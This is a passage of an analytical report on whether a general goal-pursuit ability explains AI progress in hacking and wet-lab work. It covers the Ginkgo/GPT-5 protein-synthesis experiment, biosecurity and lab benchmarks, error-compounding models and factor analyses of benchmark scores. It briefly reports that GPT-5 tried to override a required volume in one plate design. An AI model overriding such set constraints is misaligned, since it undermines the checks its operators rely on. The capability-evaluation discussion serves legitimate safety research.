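The team ran six rounds in six months, covering 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. The paper also gives larger totals of over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports these larger totals. The best mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best previously published recipe ($698), and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

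GPT-5 did some of what a good experimenter does. In its notebook entries for the first round, it criticised the large variation between wells that should have been identical, which exceeded 40% on some plates. Ginkgo's staff adjusted the chemical stocks, and the typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 additional reagents, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. It proposed some that had been important in the previous best recipe before anyone had shown it the paper describing that recipe. Those proposals are impressive, but they are mainly evidence that GPT-5 knows biochemistry.

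Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override a required volume to fit in more of the other ingredients. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. The low error rate reflects both GPT-5 and the checking software, which had already removed many faulty designs.

It is not clear how much of the 40% is due to GPT-5's choices. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The standard protocol set a fixed dose of each, smaller than in that recipe, which Ginkgo's robots added to every well. The published prices and yields imply that the cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, and that more than four-fifths of this drop came from using less lysate and DNA. GPT-5's contribution was to find mixtures of the other ingredients that raised the yield despite these lower doses.

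Before the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper with the best earlier recipe. Around the same time, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA template and improved the lysate preparation. Cost and yield both improved sharply in that round, which Smith and colleagues attribute to the combination of these changes. They did not test a conventional optimisation program on the same equipment, so we don't know how much a simpler method would have gained from testing nearly 30,000 mixtures.

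The size of the improvement also depends on the container. The $422 figure comes from two-millilitre tubes, which people ran by hand. In the robots' small wells, where reactions get less oxygen, the same mixture yielded 0.29 grams per litre, against an estimated 0.25 for the earlier recipe. A different mixture yielded 0.72 in the wells, though with large variation. In tubes, it cost only slightly more than the first, at $430 per gram, so it may be more useful for an automated laboratory.

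OpenAI also acknowledges that the team optimised for one protein in one cell-free system, and that people had to improve protocols and handle reagents. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the good mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared clearly on a standard gel. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' instructions, so that GPT-5 would work on biology instead of debugging.

Because of that division of labour, the experiment is better evidence than ABC-Bench of how well a model chooses experiments. Better coding can't easily explain a good choice of ingredients, although GPT-5 did write code to analyse data in the later rounds. The work lasted six months, but it required less persistence from GPT-5 than that might suggest. People and software moved the project from one round to the next, returned the data in an orderly form and decided which new reagents to buy, so GPT-5 mainly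 had to make good use of each set of results.

Google Research has since built a similar system, described in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026). Agents connected to laboratory robots designed molecules, received the test results and designed better ones. They found proteins that bind to cancer targets with single-digit nanomolar strength, meaning that a concentration below ten billionths of a mole per litre occupies half of the targets. Google presents the work as building blocks for autonomous wet labs. But binding strength measures the quality of the final molecule, so it can't separate good decisions by the agents from the advantage of testing many candidates quickly.

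A test of judgement alone would remove that ambiguity, and OpenAI's Bio-Probe comes close. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the test. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. It doesn't have to operate a robot or write a program. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model can't have memorised the answers. With only 21 results, however, one model would have to do much better than another for us to be confident that the difference wasn't chance.

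### Running a whole project

The laboratory test most like a cyber range comes from Sequitur Research and also appears in the GPT-6.2 system card. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, then design a two-stage assessment to confirm that the changes had worked. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiments, operate the instruments, handle samples, interpret data and recover from its own mistakes, with no human guidance once a run had begun. Turner describes the design but doesn't report a score. OpenAI has not yet decided what level of performance would be concerning.

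In principle, this is the best laboratory test of general goal pursuit so far, because the model must notice that an experiment has failed and change the plan, over a long project and without a person pasting in error messages. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, with several resources to support the model, which makes the task easier than it would be in an ordinary laboratory.

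Simulation is a more serious weakness in laboratory tests than in cybersecurity tests. A cyber range runs real operating systems and programs, so a command that works there will usually work on the same software elsewhere. A simulated laboratory replaces cells and chemicals with written rules, so the model never has to deal with the ways a real experiment can fail that those rules leave out.

Real automated laboratories often fail in mundane ways. The A-Lab in Berkeley makes and tests new materials around the clock, using robots and a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the robots stop when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. When they can't reset themselves, a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed.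 Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

The A-Lab has also had trouble with the last step of a project, establishing what the result means. In 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. The A-Lab uses its own specialised agent, so it is not a test of frontier models. But it illustrates how much of level 4 depends on equipment and outside checking, neither of which a better model automatically improves.

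### Which comparisons are sound

The cyber results form a trend because AISI gave many models the same tasks, estimated how long each task takes an expert, and kept the token budget fixed. No set of laboratory results meets all three conditions.

| Evidence | Models tested | Human help during the work | Sound comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's questions, protocols and troubleshooting | Successive models, 2022 to October 2025 | None | Newer models with older ones, and models with experts |
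| ABC-Bench robot task in simulation | Eight, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | None | Models with each other, below the ceiling |
| ABC-Bench physical trials | o4-mini-high | Photographs, contents of wells, error messages | None across models |
| Ginkgo's automated laboratory | GPT-5 | Robot instructions, reagents, better lysate and DNA | Final recipe with the earlier one, with reservations |
| Sequitur's simulated project | GPT-6.2 Astra | None after the start | Only with models given the same simulation |

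AISI's tests of advice are the nearest equivalent to the cyber series. They show that models went from worse than experts to much better within about three years. But this rate of progress can't be compared with the doubling of the cyber time horizon, because the test scores have a maximum, while a time horizon can keep doubling for as long as there are longer tasks to set. Experts score 44% on biology troubleshooting, so even a perfect model could score only 127% above them, and the best model is already almost 90% above. The published results of the advice tests also end in October 2025, before the largest jumps in hacking.

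In the other results, newer models worked at higher levels: o4-mini-high wrote robot code, GPT-5 chose experiments, and GPT-6.2 Astra attempted a whole project. However, nobody gave o4-mini-high the Ginkgo laboratory or GPT-5 the Sequitur project, so we don't know that the older models would have failed. The amount of help also varied, with no consistent relation to the level. o4-mini-high wrote its own robot script, while Ginkgo's staff wrote GPT-5's. Part of the apparent improvement may come from researchers attempting more ambitious projects and companies connecting their models to better equipment.

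Repeated tests of laboratory work are rare partly because physical experiments are slow and expensive. Even AISI's hardest cyber range is cheap enough for evaluators to run a model on it a dozen times and do the same with the next model. The Ginkgo project took six months and hundreds of plates. Axios gives the same dependence on physical experiments as the reason AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics.

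A comparable laboratory series would give each new model the same level 3 and level 4 tasks, with the same help and budget, and would time skilled people on them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which does part of this by comparing successive models on 100 routine problems of interpreting raw data. The clearest measured gains so far are in advice and robot code, where more knowledge and better programming could explain most of the improvement. The Ginkgo experiment showed that a frontier model can choose useful experiments, but it did not measure how quickly models have improved at choosing them.

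## How could one general ability raise performance in both domains?

A general ability could improve both hacking and laboratory work by making each step slightly more reliable. This might help one domain more than the other, so uneven progress would not by itself rule out a common cause.

### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

Take an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* and fails the whole task if it gets any step wrong. If the steps are independent, it completes *n* of them with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

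*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error at *p* = 0.99, and about 693 at *p* = 0.999. Its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, but it could handle tasks ten times as long because it would err on one step in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

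*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this relation and then tests real models on a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for more turns, although they had no more relevant knowledge than the smaller ones.

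The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more it made at turn 100. Making models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason at length before answering did. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

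On the same task, adding up many numbers in a single reply, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. A test of single steps would have shown no visible difference between these two models. Sinha and colleagues consider success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real agents choose among many possible actions and can undo some of their mistakes.

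### Is the failure rate constant?

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the minutes a person would need. Ord found that a constant chance of failure in each of those minutes fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did. An agent's 50% time horizon would then be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

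Under this model, the 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which is close given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. This could be because people recover better from mistakes, or because the sample mixed stronger and weaker people.

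Ord has since revised the hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data used a curve with an extra parameter, *k*, which is 1 if the failure rate stays constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) reported that *k* was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The value of *k* hardly differed between older and newer models. Newer models had longer horizons because their failure rate was lower throughout the task, which is what a general gain in reliability would produce.

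A falling failure rate may only reflect hard tasks dropping out early, though. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing per minute on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. At first, the average rate is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed at most of the hard tasks, and the average rate among the runs still going is about 1.6%, even though no task has become safer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that one can't tell from the usual kind of success curve whether this is happening or the failure rate is really falling, or even rising.

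Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. A model worked through a chain of small calculations, each of which used the previous result. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the same first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The same pattern appeared in three more experiments, one with a different model. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

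The result comes from two small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the effect may differ in size for frontier agents. But it suggests a second way that general ability could help models complete longer tasks. A model that handles the clutter of a long task better makes fewer errors, even on steps it could already do.

### What recovery changes

Under the formula *p*ⁿ, any error is fatal, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and fix its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the formula only as a baseline and offers a model with three states: on track, off track and failed. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability *q*. Once off track, it recovers with probability *r* or fails permanently with probability *b*.

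With the paper's illustrative values of *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, an agent that never recovers has an even chance of lasting about 44 steps. If *r* is 0.45, it has an even chance of lasting about 245 steps, although it makes mistakes just as often. Better recovery can therefore extend the length of tasks an agent can complete as much as a large cut in the error rate would.

The same paper cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which the agents rarely caught their own errors. In another set of runs, when one tool call deviated from the usual route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate too. Errors therefore cluster, contrary to the assumption that steps are independent.

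Recovery may also be less general than the hypothesis requires. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors, one earlier and one later, to see whether recovering from one error helps an agent recover from another. Agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors when both errors were the same type, but from only 47.5% when the types differed. Some types are harder to fix, which may explain part of the gap. Agents that only partly recovered completed about as few tasks as agents that didn't recover at all.

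### Shared and domain-specific failures

When errors are rare, −ln *p* is almost equal to the chance of failure per step. That chance can be split into a part *g*, shared by both domains, and a part *d*, specific to one of them. An agent that loses track of its goal adds to *g*. One that misunderstands how an enzyme works adds to *d* for laboratory work. The 50% length is then:

*n* = ln 2 / (*g* + *d*)

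In this invented example, hacking has a small domain part, laboratory work has a large one, and a new model cuts the shared part from 0.010 to 0.002.

| | *d* | 50% length at *g* = 0.010 | 50% length at *g* = 0.002 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.002 | 58 steps | 173 steps | Threefold |
| Laboratory work | 0.020 | 23 steps | 32 steps | About a third |

The whole gain in both rows comes from the same cause, but one gain is far larger than the other. The common-cause hypothesis would be true here, but not its strongest version, in which a gain in one domain predicts an equal gain in the other. An agent with no shared failures would still manage only 35 steps of laboratory work, because domain-specific failures would limit it.

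The domain-specific part, *d*, could plausibly be large. METR estimates that models' time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. In a laboratory, *d* would also include gaps in practical knowledge and trouble with equipment.

General and domain-specific improvements also reinforce each other. In the example, halving *d* for laboratory work would increase the length of task the old model can handle by 50% (from 23 steps to 35) and the new model by 83% (from 32 to 58). A developer that added biology training to the new model might credit the training with a gain that depended partly on better general ability.

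An agent that learns to recover from two-thirds of its errors, whatever their source, cuts the sum *g* + *d* to a third. Starting from the old model, hacking would again reach 173 steps and laboratory work would reach 69, a threefold gain in both. A general improvement in fixing errors could therefore help both domains equally, whereas a general improvement in avoiding them helps more in the domain with the smaller *d*. In practice, the gains from fixing errors would probably be unequal, because a failed command usually produces an error message within seconds, while a contaminated sample may look normal until the next day.

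The model shows how a common cause could produce unequal gains, but it can't establish that a common cause produced them. *g* includes anything both domains share, including coding skill, so the rival explanation based on coding fits the same equation. The two lengths measured for one AI system also can't determine three unknowns, and lengths of 58 and 23 steps are compatible with any value of *g* from 0 to 0.012.

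Comparing two models helps a little more. If only *g* differs between them, the failure rate per step should fall by the same absolute amount in both domains (0.008 in the example). But testing this requires steps of the same size in each domain, and there is no obvious way to equate a network command with the transfer of a drop of liquid.

### What the shared part might contain

Planning is the most obvious candidate, since a hacker has to decide which machine to try next and a biologist has to decide which control to include. However, *LEAD* (2026), which studies long puzzles, attributes many failures to carrying out a plan rather than making one. Models also failed in the running-total experiment, even though they were given the whole plan. Planning probably matters more when an agent has to discover how its environment works. *OdysseyArena* (2026) tests this kind of task and examines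 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the model settled on a poor strategy too early instead of testing alternatives.

Keeping track of state means remembering what has happened and what is now true, such as which passwords an agent has found or which wells already contain DNA. In 27 of the 47 failed runs, the model had collected the information it needed but didn't use it later. Many runs failed for more than one reason.

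Agents appear to be particularly weak at noticing failure. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and fixing their own errors than at recognising errors from outside. After noticing a failure, an agent also has to try something different. In 13 of the OdysseyArena failures, the model kept repeating an action after the environment had flagged it as invalid.

Skill with tools is only partly general, because both domains use a command line but only laboratory automation uses a liquid-handling robot. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that agents had made solid progress at single uses of a tool but remained unreliable over many turns. An agent can therefore know how to use each tool and still fail to combine them.

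These components may not improve together. A model could get better at remembering passwords without getting better at recognizing when its results may be wrong. If the components do improve separately, "general goal pursuit" would be a name for several abilities, each of which might matter more in one domain than in the other.

### Learning over a long run

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, is the broadest test of these components working together. Each of its 134 tasks gives an agent at least 12 hours to work, submit results, receive feedback and try again. Human experts needed an average of about 57 hours per task. The six task categories are science and machine learning, software, optimisation, professional work, mathematical proofs, and games. They do not include hacking or wet-lab work.

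In one example of learning from feedback, an agent based on GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves from the raw data. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The agent first built a crude analysis that the judge could score. It then divided the remaining error into smaller problems, found that one component caused most of the loss, and concentrated on that. Later, it kept the parts that worked while repairing the rest.

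More attempts can raise the best score by luck alone. To check for this, the ByteDance team gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six two-hour runs that each started from scratch. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, against 36.1 for the best of the six short runs, so the agent was using what it had learned. Memory also helped. On 42 tasks, a version with a context window of a million tokens finished 4.4 points ahead of one limited to 200,000.

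Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score followed a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent, *S*max is the highest score the model would approach, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply the score rises. The same form fitted all six categories, but this is weak evidence of a shared ability because individual tasks progressed in jumps and plateaus, and the curve became smooth only when averaged over many tasks.

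EdgeBench also measured how fast newer models learn. It used 18 tasks on which models' first attempts scored about the same, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. That improvement grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A trend through the two best models at each date doubles roughly every three months. More frequent attempts don't explain the growth, because a larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best.

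This is the best direct evidence that models have become better at learning from results, which both hacking and experimental work require. But models with equal first scores may still differ in knowledge, and one that knows more physics can make better use of a hint about gravitational waves. All the models also worked through coding tools, so better programming could have sped up their learning. Differences between domains also remained large. After 12 hours, GLM-5.1 led GPT-5.4 in professional work, 43.5 to 38.8, but was far behind in mathematics, 24.6 to 40.8.

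### Having an ability and using it

The goal-directedness ratio separates a model's abilities from how fully it uses them. To estimate what a model could achieve with full use of its skills, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For the tower task, they measured a model's error when it only had to estimate a block's height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the blocks with the greatest estimated heights. If the model did worse than the simulated builder, it wasn't fully using its abilities.

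The four tasks tested with this method were gathering information, thinking hard about how to divide blocks into two equal towers, planning and building those towers despite random disruptions, and a combination of all three. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger job. GPT-4o could build almost any tower it was told to build, but when it also had to choose the design, it did no better than models that were worse at building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still performed below its ability.

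Ranking the models by how fully they used their abilities gave roughly the same order on all four tasks, and that order had little to do with how well they performed. This suggests that use of ability is a fairly stable trait. But all four tasks used the same simple world of blocks, so the result doesn't establish that the trait carries over across domains. Everitt and colleagues call for testing on hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

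Their results are also old, since the newest model they tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out models that reason at length because these often invented the environment's replies. *GDM paper*, a short critique, adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 already scored above 95%, so the test can barely show whether later models are more goal-directed. On tasks this simple, fuller use of existing ability could explain very little of the progress since early 2025, though harder tasks may leave more ability unused.

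A newer test suggests that they do. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a sequence of 60 items of eight types, three common and five rare. A model could claim only three types, and it scored a point whenever a type it had claimed came up. The best policy is to wait until a type repeats before claiming it. The items were coloured balls in one version and mathematical problems in another, where the model claimed a type by writing a reusable script to solve it.

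Claude Opus 4.8 made 4% of its claims the first time it saw a type in the version with balls, compared with 99% in the version with scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 24% to 100%. The sequences were the same in both versions, so the models could evidently solve the planning problem but stopped doing so when they had to write working code. Coding is among the things these models do best, so a lack of domain skill is an unlikely explanation. More likely, working on the immediate problem kept them from following the longer plan. If such a small change of setting can disrupt general goal pursuit, a gain measured on office work or games might not carry over to a computer network or a laboratory.

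### Can general goal pursuit be measured separately?

If we infer general goal pursuit from scores on hacking and laboratory tasks, we can't then use it to explain those scores. An independent measure must come from other tasks and separate goal pursuit from the knowledge and skill those tasks require. Everitt and colleagues' method does this only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, and it measures models' use of their abilities, not the abilities themselves.

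Probes, which are simple programs trained to read a model's internal activity, can help distinguish an agent that represents the goal's location incorrectly from one that represents it correctly but goes elsewhere. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate small grids with walls. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as some of the agent's planned moves. The agent's actions mostly agreed with this map.

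Behaviour alone can be misleading, because a success rate may not show that an agent was distracted. When Arghal and colleagues added a useless key, the agent still reached the goal in almost 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key.

Grids are unusually easy to study because the researchers know the correct map and the best move from every square. Nobody has the equivalent for a large network or an unfinished experiment. As Arghal and colleagues summarise it, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that behavioural measures fail when goals are underspecified or the situation is uncertain, as in much real hacking and most research.

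A more practical approach is to use tasks that involve no code, security or biology, and to supply all the knowledge they need, as Sinha and colleagues did. The score would usefully measure general goal pursuit if it predicted success on long tasks in both domains better than short tests of coding and subject knowledge did. Their running-total task is too narrow for this because a run fails at the first mistake, so models get no credit for recovering.

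## Do scores in different domains rise together, and does that show a common cause?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. In most published collections of scores, a single statistical dimension accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the differences between models. A general ability could produce this pattern, but so could anything else that improves steadily from one generation of models to the next. None of the collections includes both hacking tests and laboratory automation tests, so they can't show whether scores in these two domains rise together.

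### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. In this invented example, five models take three tests.

| Model | Coding | Science questions | Image puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 60 |

The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two tests' scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Here coding and science correlate at 0.9, coding and image puzzles at 0.6, and science and image puzzles at 0.7.

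Because the columns overlap so much, one number per model can replace most of the table. To find it, a researcher puts all the tests on the same scale and looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. This sum is the first principal component. In the example, it accounts for 82% of the variation in the table. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only a third. For *K* tests whose correlations average *r*, the share is roughly:

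share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

So the share is little more than a summary of how strongly the tests correlate on average.

Factor analysis in the strict sense splits each score into a part that depends on one or more shared factors and a part unique to that test. A test's loading is how strongly it depends on a factor. Factors explain only the variation that tests share, whereas a principal component also picks up some of the noise in single tests, so percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable. A single factor that accounts for much of the variation across many tests is a general factor, such as the one the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed for human intelligence in 1904. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

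Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers often use a check called parallel analysis. They generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components in the real data that are larger than those the random tables usually produce.

### How much one dimension explains

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard tests. A single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores, and every test had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers.

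*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a later snapshot of the same company's leaderboard, so the two results are not independent. Of the 548 entries in July 2026, 96 had scores on all twelve tests Zhu chose. Some entries were the same model at different reasoning settings. The average correlation between tests was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. This equals the variation of 9.5 tests, whereas the first component of a comparable table of random numbers rarely accounts for more than 1.8 tests' worth. No other component was larger than chance would explain.

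Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses a more varied collection, the 39 benchmarks then combined in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured a smaller share of the variation there, about half. Many models had never taken many of the tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they are.

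The index puts models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduces the method for combining the tests. Epoch AI links a model's index value to its expected score on each test through an S-shaped curve, which is steep for some tests and shallow for others. Epoch AI therefore assumes a single dimension when it builds the index. The assumption fits the data well, but a good fit can't show what the dimension consists of.

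Critics also object that the results depend on which models and tests researchers include. *ADELE technical blog* argues that studies disagree about the number of factors because the population of models keeps changing and the tests cover too little of what models might do. In Haznitrama and colleagues' own results, for example, an image version of a classic abstract-reasoning test correlated at only 0.09 with models' average score on standard benchmarks. They tested only ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher, but including many such tests might make the general factor much weaker.

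### What one dimension leaves out

After the general component, Epoch AI found a second one of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as office work, operating a computer and building factories in the game Factorio, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

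Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them together because customers want them all. Either world would produce a large first component. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

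The second component suggests that skill at agentic tasks is partly a separate ability, as general goal pursuit would be. This complicates the common-cause hypothesis, because if that skill is separate, the large first component can't simply be general goal pursuit. Many of the tests behind the first component are questions with a single answer, which a model can get right without acting, checking a result or recovering from a mistake.

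Zhu looked for a similar distinction among the twelve tests, four of which involve paid professional work or many steps with tools, such as a bank's workflows. After adjusting for release date, Zhu found that these four did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then hid models' scores on each of the four in turn and predicted them from the other eleven tests. Predictions based on three factors explained 81% of the variation in the hidden scores, slightly more than the 77% explained by predictions from a simple average.

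The two analyses give different results because they use different criteria. In a table of this size, a second dimension has to account for as much variation as 1.57 tests to be distinguishable from chance, and the real one accounted for only 0.91. A dimension that small can still slightly improve predictions. Using three factors also improved the predictions for most of the other eight tests, so the advantage was not specific to work tasks. The advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall.

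When Zhu extracted three factors despite the structural result, all four work tests loaded mainly on the same factor. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, loaded mainly on a different one, along with tests of academic knowledge. This is weak evidence that completing long tasks differs from writing code. But a knowledge test that penalises false answers also loaded mainly on the same factor as the work tests, so that factor isn't purely about long tasks.

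Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and six tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. In the table below, misfit measures how badly a structure reproduces the observed correlations, so lower is better. Prediction measures how well the structure separates right from wrong answers in data held back from the analysis, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

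| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each test | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through one ability per test | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One ability per test, all correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus unrelated abilities for each test | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus correlated abilities for each test | 0.04 | 0.77 |

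Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, which does well on both measures. The sixth reproduces the correlations best but predicts individual answers much worse, which suggests that it fits chance patterns in the data. The first includes no general ability and predicts individual answers as well as the fifth, but it can't explain why the tests correlate.

Their results also show that improving one skill can come with losses in another even when there is a strong general factor. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor. Skill specific to following instructions depended heavily on how developers had tuned the model, not on its size, and some tuning that improved it coincided with worse performance on reasoning puzzles set in stories. Hacking and laboratory work could likewise share a general factor while a developer's choices improved one and worsened the other.

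Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. Krakauer acknowledges that the last group contains only four models. Newer models also score near the maximum on some of the older tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

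Krakauer also removed the first component from a set of five tests, found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and interpreted this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. However, the first component is close to the average of the five tests, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores sum to roughly zero. With five equally weighted tests, this makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25 whether or not models specialise.

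### Why a general factor need not be a cause

Suppose eight successive models take one hacking test and one laboratory test. Both sets of scores rise along a straight line, with small deviations.

| Model | Hacking score | Hacking trend | Deviation | Laboratory score | Laboratory trend | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | +2 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | −2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
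| 3 | 28 | 30 | −2 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 40 | +2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 47 | 45 | +2 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| 7 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 53 | 55 | −2 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 62 | 60 | +2 |

The raw scores correlate at 0.99, and the first component accounts for 99.5% of the variation. Removing the straight-line trends reduces the correlation to exactly zero, so a model that was unusually good at hacking for its generation was no better than expected on the laboratory test. The first component's share falls to 50%, the lowest possible for two tests.

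The correlation of 0.99 therefore shows only that both scores rose over time. Any two skills that improve steadily will correlate like this, even if separate teams developed them independently. But the correlation of zero after removing the trends doesn't refute a common cause. If general goal pursuit had improved by the same amount with every model and had driven both trends, removing the trends would have removed its whole effect. Eight models are also too few for a sensitive test, because a correlation between the deviations from the trends would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level.

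Scores in different domains could rise together for several reasons. Newer models have often been larger, and developers have trained them with more computation and data. More money pays for all of this, as well as for specialists and practice tasks in each separate domain. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a long period correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. This may have inflated the average rank correlation of 0.73 that it found among 15 benchmarks.

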